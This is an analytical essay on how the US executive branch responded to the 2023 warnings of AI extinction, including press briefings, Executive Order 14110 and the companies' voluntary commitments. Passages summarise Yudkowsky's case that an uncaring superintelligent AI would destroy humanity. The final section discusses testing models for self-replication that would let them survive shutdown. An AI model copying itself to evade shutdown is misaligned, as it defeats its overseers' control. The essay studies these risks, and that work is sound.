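# How the United States executive branch responded to warnings of AI catastrophe in 2023

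## The warnings of 2023 and the terms for judging a government's response

In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Over the following months, President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies, issued Executive Order 14110, and sent Vice President Kamala Harris to London to speak about the dangers of AI. Congress passed no general law on AI that year, so the American response came almost entirely from the executive branch.

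It is harder to say how far these measures responded to the extinction warnings in particular. A government may believe a warning and act on it, use the warning's urgency for other purposes, or do something unusual but small. To tell these apart, we need to know what the people giving the warnings asked for, what the president had the power to do, and what it would mean for a government to accept that something threatens human survival.

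### What the warners said

The first warning was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released that month, for at least six months. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

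The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might eventually replace humans, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The moratorium was a drastic demand, but any legislature might have debated the others. The signatories cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, as precedents for the pause.

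Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades arguing that superhuman AI would be dangerous, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. In an article in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a far more intelligent system that did not care would use the matter they are made of for something else. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argued that they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

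He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a falling ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, and tracking of all sales of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He wrote that the countries enforcing the halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added that he meant a nuclear power's threat to retaliate should not protect its data centers, and that he was not calling for first use of nuclear weapons.

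The third warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May, was one sentence long. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, in the New York Times. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

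The signatories proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, came closest in the press release, where he asked for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. A government could therefore agree with the whole May statement without committing to any particular action, whereas agreeing with Yudkowsky would commit it to a global ban backed by the threat of airstrikes.

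### What the executive branch could do

Four parts of the executive branch responded to the warnings. The president directs the federal agencies and signs executive orders. The vice president has almost no power of her own to command those agencies, and Harris brought company leaders together and spoke for the administration at home and abroad. The National Security Council, a body of senior officials that the president chairs, advises him on foreign and defense policy, and its staff coordinate the departments' work. The Commerce Department deals with companies directly. It contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes technical standards and guidance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defense.

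An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mostly to agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained that this authority is considered an inherent part of the office. But an order can have the force of law only where the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or that Congress has delegated, according to another report from the service, also titled *Executive Orders*.

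In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court applied that limit to stop President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* quotes Justice Hugo Black's rule that the power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or" from the Constitution. Truman had cited a wartime emergency, but a president does not gain new powers simply by calling something vital to the nation.

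Biden could tell agencies how to use existing laws, what to study, what to buy and what guidance to publish. He could not appropriate money, set up an AI licensing system without a statute, or impose requirements on companies that existing law did not allow. A later president can revoke an executive order, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of one that rests on delegated power, according to a summary of Richards's report posted on beSpacific, a legal research site.

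The main public steps between March and November 2023 were these:

- **30 March:** A reporter raised Yudkowsky's article at the White House press briefing, an exchange that a reader noted under an online copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.
- **4 May:** Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.
- **21 July:** Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
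- **12 September:** Eight more companies joined them.
- **30 October:** Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November:** Harris spoke in London, on the day the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

The order of events does little to show whether the warnings caused the government's response. The July commitments came about seven weeks after the extinction statement, but Harris had met with the companies almost four weeks before the statement. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have given any administration reason to meet with them.

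### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, set out a theory of what happens when a warning of this kind succeeds. People come to treat the issue as a threat to survival that justifies steps outside normal politics. The three call this process securitization and write that it "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Most public issues never get that far, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. Governments ignore some and handle others as ordinary politics, where officials and legislators argue, spend and regulate under the usual procedures.

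Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates the terms. Prime Minister Tony Blair told the country that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction posed a grave threat. This was a securitizing move, a public claim that something threatens the survival of something valued. The valued thing, called the referent object, was the security of Britain and its allies. Blair's audience was the people whose agreement he needed for the move to succeed. Acceptance is an audience's agreement that the threat is real and grave. The invasion was the extraordinary measure, a step that the threat is supposed to justify and that a government would not take, or the public would not tolerate, in ordinary politics.

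Blair had two audiences. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) cite the scholar Paul Roe's point that voters withheld their moral support while Parliament gave its formal agreement. The formal agreement was enough for war, so Balzacq and colleagues advise looking for the "enabling audience", the one that can empower a government to act.

One can ask whether American officials accepted the extinction warnings without first settling whether AI could cause extinction. The United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that nobody ever found, and people may never believe a warning about a real danger.

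The theory is weaker on how an observer could tell that an audience has accepted a threat. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim resonate enough for emergency measures to be justifiable, which Balzacq and colleagues find vague. They discuss a proposal to look for a change in policy, but object that policies change by degrees, so it is unclear how much change would count as acceptance. A more basic problem is that officials can change a policy for reasons unrelated to the threat, or believe in the threat and change nothing. Critical Legal Thinking counts a securitization as successful only when the audience accepts both the threat and the proposed countermeasures. It seems better to use "acceptance" only for agreement about the danger, and to treat agreement to a particular remedy as a further step.

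"Extraordinary" is also hard to define. The 1998 definition depends on a distinction between normal and exceptional politics, and some later scholars doubt that there is one. Balzacq's definition requires only a "customised policy" that people believe they must adopt at once. Extreme measures, at least, are easy to recognize. Kirk and McDonald (2021) observe in *The Politics of Exceptionalism* that leaders who spoke of being "at war" with the virus during the COVID-19 pandemic frequently tied that language to expanded police powers and national lockdowns. Pandemics were one of the two comparisons in the May statement.

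Members of the Copenhagen School mostly distrust securitization because it can free governments from legal and political restraint. They prefer desecuritization, which means no longer describing an issue as a threat to survival and returning it to ordinary political debate. Some critics reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, are dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. A mild response to a warning can therefore seem negligent or sensible, depending on which view one holds.

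### Humanity as the referent object

Blair spoke for a nation, but the people who warned about AI in 2023 spoke mostly for the human species, which makes a securitizing move harder to complete. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) recalls why Buzan and Wæver's school had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast one another as threats, while it is harder to find an audience for claims made on behalf of the whole world. Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea of macrosecuritization to cover cases above the level of the state. In these cases, people present a danger as a threat to something larger than any one country, in the widest case humanity itself, and many smaller security concerns are organized around that threat.

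Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why these larger attempts keep failing. Its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears starts from the premise that no world authority can speak for humanity or protect it, so the decision falls to the great powers. Their leaders can understand the danger in two ways. In what Sears called humanity securitization, the technology endangers everyone and states must restrain it together. In national securitization, the danger is a rival state, and staying ahead of it seems sensible. When the second view prevails, he argued, leaders fear the rival more than the common threat and the macrosecuritization fails.

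Sears compared the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the state, and what political leaders believed about the threat. On his account, the beliefs of a few people in Washington would matter a great deal. He died on 16 March 2023, days before the pause letter, so he did not tailor the account to that year's events.

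Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, are less pessimistic about national security. They studied twenty-five American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press, and they argue that a state can protect humanity while acting only in its own interest. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon, and so requires its own companies to limit what their models can do in biology, other countries become safer too. They worry about a government that mainly fears a rival will get powerful AI first, because such a government has reason to hurry.

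The warnings of 2023 fit the idea of macrosecuritization to different degrees. Yudkowsky's article fits it closely. He named humanity as the referent object, the thing in danger, told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", and conceded in his later notes that an alliance ready to strike countries outside the agreement would be extraordinary. The pause letter also had a referent object on that scale, human civilization, and proposed a measure to protect it. The May statement fits less clearly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as a macrosecuritization in the language of threat, since its signatories spoke of extinction and placed AI beside nuclear war. They are surely right about the referent object, but the measure is more doubtful, because a "global priority" could mean emergency powers or a larger research budget.

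### The White House as audience and speaker

The people who signed these warnings could not make law, so they needed to persuade governments. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI work were based, that meant persuading Biden and his officials, among others.

They were also potential speakers. The president could act alone only within powers that the Constitution gave him or that Congress had already delegated. He would have needed Congress as his enabling audience, and probably some public support, to get a licensing law or a binding moratorium on training. To win that support, he might have made a securitizing move of his own, telling legislators and voters that AI threatened their survival. Blair had likewise been both audience and speaker, since he received intelligence assessments and then argued from them in Parliament.

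A government can play either role without the other. Officials might accept that AI could end in catastrophe but never say so to Congress, because they judged a quiet use of existing law more likely to work. They might also talk of grave danger without much believing in it, because alarm helps to pass a bill. The meaning of an official's remark therefore depends on whom it was for. An answer to a reporter who asks about extinction is some evidence of what the White House accepted as an audience, while an appeal to legislators for new powers is evidence of a move.

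Company leaders also had two roles, as they were among the sources of the warning and ran firms whose conduct officials were trying to influence. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement in May, and in July their companies were among those that made promises at the White House. Some officials may have given the warning more weight because executives do not usually describe their own products as a danger to humanity. Others may have suspected that the executives wanted favorable rules.

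### Three readings of the response

More than one of the following readings can be true. A government can accept a warning and still describe it differently in public, or take an unusual step because of one part of a warning while ignoring the rest. But each reading makes a different claim, and different evidence bears on it.

One possibility is that the administration accepted the warnings, meaning that officials came to agree that AI might cause human extinction or escape human control, and considered the danger grave. The best evidence would be officials saying so in their own voice, especially unprompted, together with measures that make little sense unless they believed it. Evidence against would be officials avoiding the question when asked directly, or attributing the fear to others and changing the subject. Silence alone should count for less, since politicians keep many of their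 beliefs to themselves. Measures without a stated reason are also weak evidence, because a safety test that might catch a system escaping control might also catch one that helps a hacker.

A government selectively reframes a warning when it takes up part of it but changes which dangers it covers or who is in danger. For instance, an official might apply the word "existential" to discrimination, fraud or disinformation, or describe a threat to national security where the scientists had described a threat to humanity. Either would be evidence of reframing. It would be evidence against reframing if officials continued to address extinction and loss of control and added other harms. The judgment also depends on which warning is used for comparison. The signatories of the pause letter themselves complained of propaganda and lost jobs, so an official who talked about disinformation was not distorting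 their letter, but would have been changing the subject of the May statement.

The remaining reading depends more on the powers the administration used than on what it said. It holds that the administration took a limited extraordinary measure, meaning that it went outside ordinary politics because of the threat, but only slightly and only in its treatment of a few companies. The evidence for this reading would be that the government used a legal power meant for war or emergency on a commercial industry in peacetime, gave the danger of AI as its reason, and met objections that nobody would have raised to a routine rule. The measure would not be extraordinary if the government had long used the same power in much the same way, or if makers of aircraft and medicines already had similar duties that no one thought exceptional. It would not be limited if it had reached most of the industry or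 had stopped companies from building what they planned to build.

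## Acceptance, tested on what White House officials said about extinction

On three days in the spring of 2023, reporters asked White House officials about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. None of the officials said whether it could. Their answers are the most direct public evidence on whether the administration accepted the warnings, but evasive answers are hard to interpret, so we need a stricter definition of acceptance.

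*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) uses Britain's decision to invade Iraq to divide securitization into two stages. In the "stage of identification", an audience agrees that something is a security threat. In the "stage of mobilization", it agrees to extraordinary means of dealing with it. The public's moral support belongs to the first stage and Parliament's formal support to the second.

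Acceptance means agreeing about the danger, so it belongs to the identification stage. A president could accept Yudkowsky's warning that AI might wipe out humanity but reject his remedy by refusing to halt large training runs. Requiring safety tests only out of fear of hackers would not count as accepting the warning.

Officials can also acknowledge a warning without accepting it. They can sincerely say that they have read it, that the subject matters and that they are working on it, while having no view on whether the warning is true. One test is whether someone who thought AI could never cause extinction could honestly have given the same answer. If so, the answer is only acknowledgement. Officials did not have to sound certain to pass this test, since the signatories of the May statement warned only of a risk.

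The test can show that a statement falls short of acceptance, but not that the speaker privately disbelieved the warning. What people say also depends on the setting. Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert's *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, describes a model by the scholar Mark Salter in which popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings each have their own rules of persuasion. A press secretary on camera is speaking publicly for someone else, and may say less than the same official would in a cabinet meeting.

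Some theorists do not think securitization requires an audience's acceptance. Wertman and Kaunert report that the scholar Rita Floyd wants to drop the audience from the theory because she thinks including it reflects Wæver's view of how politics should work, not how it does. If Floyd is right, the White House's beliefs would not settle whether anyone had securitized AI, though they would still help explain why the administration acted as it did.

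### Answers from the briefing room

The first exchange came on 30 March, eight days after the date on the pause letter. According to the White House transcript, a reporter told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that the letter's signatories wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022 on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a single approach to AI.

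The reporter then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she complimented the reporter on his delivery. He said the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She mentioned the comprehensive process again. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was "taking this very seriously" and that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

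The laughter does not prove that the White House dismissed the warning, because the reporter had asked his question as a joke, and people laugh at jokes about things they fear. Jean-Pierre's use of the Blueprint is better evidence of dismissal. Harris later said that it dealt with "predictable threats", and her examples were algorithmic discrimination, violations of data privacy and deepfakes. A document about those problems, published five months before Yudkowsky's article, did not answer his prediction that everyone would die. Still, someone who thought Yudkowsky was completely wrong could have given Jean-Pierre's reply, and so could someone who was worried and had not yet decided what to say.

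On 4 April, before Biden met with his council of science advisers, a reporter asked him whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." He had just told reporters that AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried risks to society, the economy and national security, according to the White House transcript. In those remarks he mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation, and spoke at more length about the harm social media had done to young people.

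Biden's answer is more candid than Jean-Pierre's, and it can still count as acceptance despite its uncertainty. But neither he nor the reporter said what kind of danger they meant. Given the opening remarks, he was probably thinking of bias, disinformation and a repeat of the harms of social media. Nobody asked him to explain, and the next question was about the indictment of his predecessor, Donald Trump (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*, 2023).

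A month later, Harris met with the chief executives of four AI companies. *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023* (Kane, 2023) lists the other attendees, who included the commerce secretary, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, Biden's main economic adviser, the White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy Bruce Reed, who led the work on AI policy. Biden dropped by. The presence of such senior officials suggests that he did not consider the subject trivial. But the White House described it as "responsible AI innovation", and a meeting on that subject would have needed much the same people whether or not anyone in the room was thinking about extinction.

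On 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a reporter told Jean-Pierre that experts now placed the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war and pandemics, and asked, "Does President Biden agree?" According to Rev's commercial transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023), she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said the country had to reduce its risks in order to seize its opportunities. She recalled that the White House had told company chiefs to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. She then said she would leave it there and let the public read the letter.

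*AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first*, a Politico newsletter (Stokols and Egan, 2023), reported that afternoon that she "wouldn't say if the president shares the belief". That is a fair summary, although she never said she was declining to answer. Seconds earlier, she had refused outright to comment on Biden's re-election campaign, and earlier in the briefing she had said bluntly that the administration did not support attacks inside Russia, "Period." On extinction, she neither gave a position nor openly refused to give one. Most likely, the White House had not settled on a view of the statement, which was only a few hours old, or had decided not to give one.

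The press office was more immediately worried about AI-generated fakes. The week before, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had spread online, and the S&P 500 briefly fell 0.3 percent, a loss that Stokols and Egan put at about $500 billion. Olivia Dalton, Jean-Pierre's deputy, told a television reporter that she dealt with inquiries about such fakes every day. When the newsletter asked for comment on AI, another press aide, Robyn Patterson, talked about deepfakes.

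On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the extinction warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, Kirby said the administration had taken "both the promise and the challenges" of AI seriously since coming into office. He mentioned the meeting with the company chiefs, said there was both promise and peril, and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

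Of all the answers from the briefing room, this one comes closest to acceptance, because the question was about extinction and the answer included the word "yes". If "this" meant the warning, Kirby was at least saying that the council did not consider it absurd. But the rest of his answer was about AI in general, and he dated the administration's concern to January 2021, long before the warnings. People can also take a warning extremely seriously without believing it, as police do with a bomb threat they think is probably a hoax.

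Kirby was willing to discuss other catastrophes. At the same briefing, he explained American policy on Ukraine by listing Biden's three priorities, one of which was "to avoid World War Three". He raised that danger unprompted and tied it to a specific restriction, the refusal to support Ukrainian strikes inside Russia. If the council had come to see extinction from AI as a comparable danger, he could have said something similar when a reporter gave him the chance.

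### What Biden said at the ceremonies

An official who dodges a question may be unprepared. Biden's July and October speeches on AI are better evidence in one respect, because he and his staff could choose what to include.

On 21 July, Biden spoke for about six minutes to announce the companies' voluntary commitments. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) record that he saw risks to "our society and our economy and our national security". He urged vigilance about the threats new technologies can pose to "our democracy and our values", warned that AI could disrupt jobs, and again used social media as his example of a powerful technology without safeguards. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although the chief executives of some of the companies he was praising, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the extinction statement.

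His tone was graver on 30 October, when he signed the executive order. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he said he was invoking the Defense Production Act, which the government uses "in the most urgent of moments", such as wartime mobilization and the development of COVID vaccines. He wanted companies to prove that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. He also told the Department of Energy to make sure AI did not create chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

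Biden's decision to give the Department of Energy that task is good evidence that he accepted some grave dangers, since he would have had no reason to do so if he thought AI could never help anyone build a weapon. But the dangers he described mostly came from people. He warned about AI "in the wrong hands", hackers, and fraudsters who can imitate a voice from a three-second recording, which he called "mind-blowing". He did not describe an AI system acting on its own against human wishes, which was the central danger in Yudkowsky's warning and one of those in the pause letter.

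The speech also bears on Roe's stage of mobilization, because the audience included members of Congress, among them the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Biden needed Congress for any law that went beyond his existing powers, and he said twice that it had to act. He praised Schumer's work on AI legislation, but the bills he asked for would limit the personal data that companies collect and ban advertising aimed at children. He told his audience that the country could meet the moment "with hope and not fear", and did not tell the legislators that humanity's survival depended on them.

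Reporters did not press him on the omission. After he signed the order, they called out questions about antisemitism, a mob at a Russian airport and the Israeli prime minister, but the transcript records none about AI.

### What moved Biden and Reed

Biden's aides described him to journalists as more anxious about AI than he appeared in public. In an interview for *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Reed said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Zients recalled the president telling his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. On 26 October, he met with aides to go over the final order. The meeting was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes, in a week that also included a mass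 shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

The best-known detail in their report is that Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, watching *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. This is the only story in their account in which an AI system itself turns on people, so it is the closest they come to describing loss of control. But it is weak evidence of what Biden believed, because Reed was telling a good anecdote and his wording implies that Biden was already worried before he saw the film.

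Reed was more specific about what had alarmed Biden in real life. The president had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling and watermarking AI content, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who sound like a relative. They report no similar link between a fear of extinction and a specific policy.

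Reed's own account is similar, with one important exception. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of him from the week of the order, describes a meeting he held in the spring with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. Reed had helped set up the center in 2018. His visitors told him that new AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed came away more convinced that AI could shake the foundations of American life, mainly by making it impossible to tell what is real. He said voice cloning kept him up at night.

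The White House also worried about homemade biological weapons, he said, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". Few signatories of the May statement would have ranked the two dangers equally, because scams do not threaten the human species.

The exception comes near the end of the profile, where it describes a debate between people who want policymakers to deal with known problems, such as biased screening of job applicants, and people who want them to prevent "seemingly sci-fi existential crises". Reed did not think the White House had to choose. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he said, and he thought Biden shared the view that "both sides of the argument are right".

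If Reed was answering a question about existential crises, this passes the test for acceptance, because nobody who thought such crises impossible could say that the people trying to prevent them were right. But the journalist wrote the description of the two sides. The profile also paraphrases Reed as speaking of AI harms of today and potential harms of tomorrow, and the latter could include a biological attack that killed thousands but fell short of extinction. Reed was also giving his own impression of what the president thought rather than reporting anything Biden had said.

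Reed is also the main source for both accounts of Biden's alarm. He had led the drafting of the order and spoke to the reporters as the administration was presenting it, and a story about a curious, worried president helped to promote it. The story may still be true, and the long meetings suggest real interest. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said that former President Barack Obama had also helped to draft the order, so the fears of Biden and Reed may not explain everything in it.

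Former officials' recollections need even more caution. Sullivan and the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, for example, could say a lot about what their colleagues believed in 2023. But AI has advanced so much since then that a former official may remember a passing worry as a firm conviction, or want credit for having seen the danger early.

### Belief or acknowledgement

Reed's remark that both sides were right and Kirby's "yes" could support the claim that the administration accepted the warnings. So could officials' behavior, which suggested they were frightened. According to the Politico profile, Reed chaired a meeting on AI three times a week, and Sullivan regularly attended. When cabinet members tried ChatGPT at a meeting that summer, someone asked whether it could make a biological weapon, and it could not.

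Officials who believed in the risk of extinction also had good reasons to keep quiet about it. Boak and O'Brien report that labor and civil rights groups, which were important allies of a Democratic president, were pressing the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. Talk of human extinction might have sounded to them like a change of subject. Officials may also have worried about causing panic. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told Stokols and Egan that everyone was trying to issue warnings "without predicting what could happen", because nobody knew. On this view, officials kept quiet out of tact, and their silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

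Tact does not explain why the answers changed so little. On 30 March, the warning that everyone would die came from one researcher, and a reporter could get a laugh by quoting him. By 31 May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. If officials were starting to accept the warning, we might expect their language to change at least slightly, with someone calling the risk credible or saying that government scientists were looking into it. Jean-Pierre and Kirby instead cited a meeting held before the statement existed and repeated that AI had both risks and benefits. Kirby did say "extremely seriously" where Jean-Pierre had said "very seriously" in March, but that is a small change given who had since signed the statement.

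The private accounts also weaken the argument that officials kept quiet out of tact. If officials were hiding a fear of extinction from the public, we would expect Reed to have revealed it in long interviews about what kept him awake, but he talked about cloned voices. He also described existing technology as "terrifying", so he was not simply trying to keep people calm.

The public record therefore offers much stronger evidence that officials acknowledged the extinction warnings than that they accepted them. It also suggests that they accepted some narrower dangers, including AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale deception, which Biden and Reed described in their own voices and gave agencies orders about. Reed's remark leaves a real possibility that he, and perhaps Biden, accepted the extinction warnings in private. Harris referred to existential threats in London on 1 November,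 in the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but her use of "existential" raises the separate question of whether she was reframing the warnings.

The administration's internal papers could settle more of this by showing what advisers wrote to Biden after the May statement, what Sullivan said at Reed's meetings and whether anyone cut the word "extinction" from a draft of the October speech. The National Archives has held these records since 20 January 2025. According to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public can request them, along with Harris's vice-presidential records, under the Freedom of Information Act from 20 January 2030, and the library may open some earlier.

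Some papers will stay closed after that date because the law exempts certain presidential records from disclosure even after five years, according to the National Archives. Others may take years to emerge. CBS News reported that a request to the George W. Bush library can take 12 years. At that pace, a historian who requested Reed's files on the first possible day would receive them in 2042.

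## Cooperation without compulsion: the voluntary commitments of 2023

White House officials avoided the question of whether AI could cause extinction while they negotiated with companies whose leaders had publicly warned that it might. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight promises about how they would test, protect and describe their AI models. The government could not punish a company for breaking these promises, and some critics thought this showed that the administration did not take the dangers seriously enough. To judge this criticism, we need to know what the companies promised, which models the promises covered and whether the companies kept them.

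### From the May meeting to sixteen signatories

The voluntary commitments grew out of Harris's meeting with four chief executives on 4 May. Biden told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as Fortune (2023) reported. According to a White House (2023) readout, the group discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems and how to evaluate them. The companies then asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity, and the White House hosted it. By 20 June, the administration was seeking commitments from companies.

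The pause letter is more likely than the extinction statement to have influenced the commitments, because officials raised testing and transparency before the statement appeared. The letter's signatories had asked for audits, watermarks and safety research in March. But people who worried only about fraud or bias also had reason to want those measures.

The seven companies that signed in July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Experts at CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, noted that they included most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build the strongest systems. A more varied group of eight, including a chip designer and a maker of image-editing software, signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence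 features, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how far the sixteen companies kept their word.

The White House also consulted twenty other governments, including those of Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. They appear in the July fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

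### The eight promises

The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document released on the day of the ceremony. The companies promised to do the following:

1. Red-team their models, which means making structured attempts to get them to fail or do harm, with help from independent experts. They would also publish their testing procedures and do research on how AI systems reach decisions and how to make them harder to misuse.
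2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous or unexpected abilities and about attempts to get around safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model. Companies would restrict access to staff who needed it and try to detect threats from insiders.
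4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, either through new bounties, contests and prizes or by adding AI systems to the bug bounty programs they already ran.
5. Develop watermarks or other records of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a company's own system had made a particular item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety tests.
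7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, support their trust and safety teams, and protect children.
8. Build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

In the eighth promise, the companies undertook to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems", nearly the opposite of what the pause letter's signatories had asked them to do.

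The commitments also had less obvious gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, noted that the companies had promised to mark sound and images but apparently not text, so AI-written disinformation could still circulate unmarked. The companies also had not agreed on when to let the public download a model's weights, as Meta did with some of its most advanced models, or said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight specific promises. It would only have ignored the White House's general statement that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe.

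### Self-replication beside discrimination

The first promise listed dangers that the companies would give "significant attention" when designing their tests. They were to check whether a model made it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it could help find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were also to study what happened when a model used tools or interacted with other systems, including whether it could control physical equipment. The list also included "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves" and ended with societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

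Self-copying is the item closest to loss of control. If a model can copy itself to computers outside the company that built it, shutting down the original will not stop the copy. Biden did not mention this danger at the ceremony, and the press fact sheet named only biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects". But the Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, said it "strongly" supported the commitments and gave biology, cyber and self-replication as examples of the dangers companies would test for.

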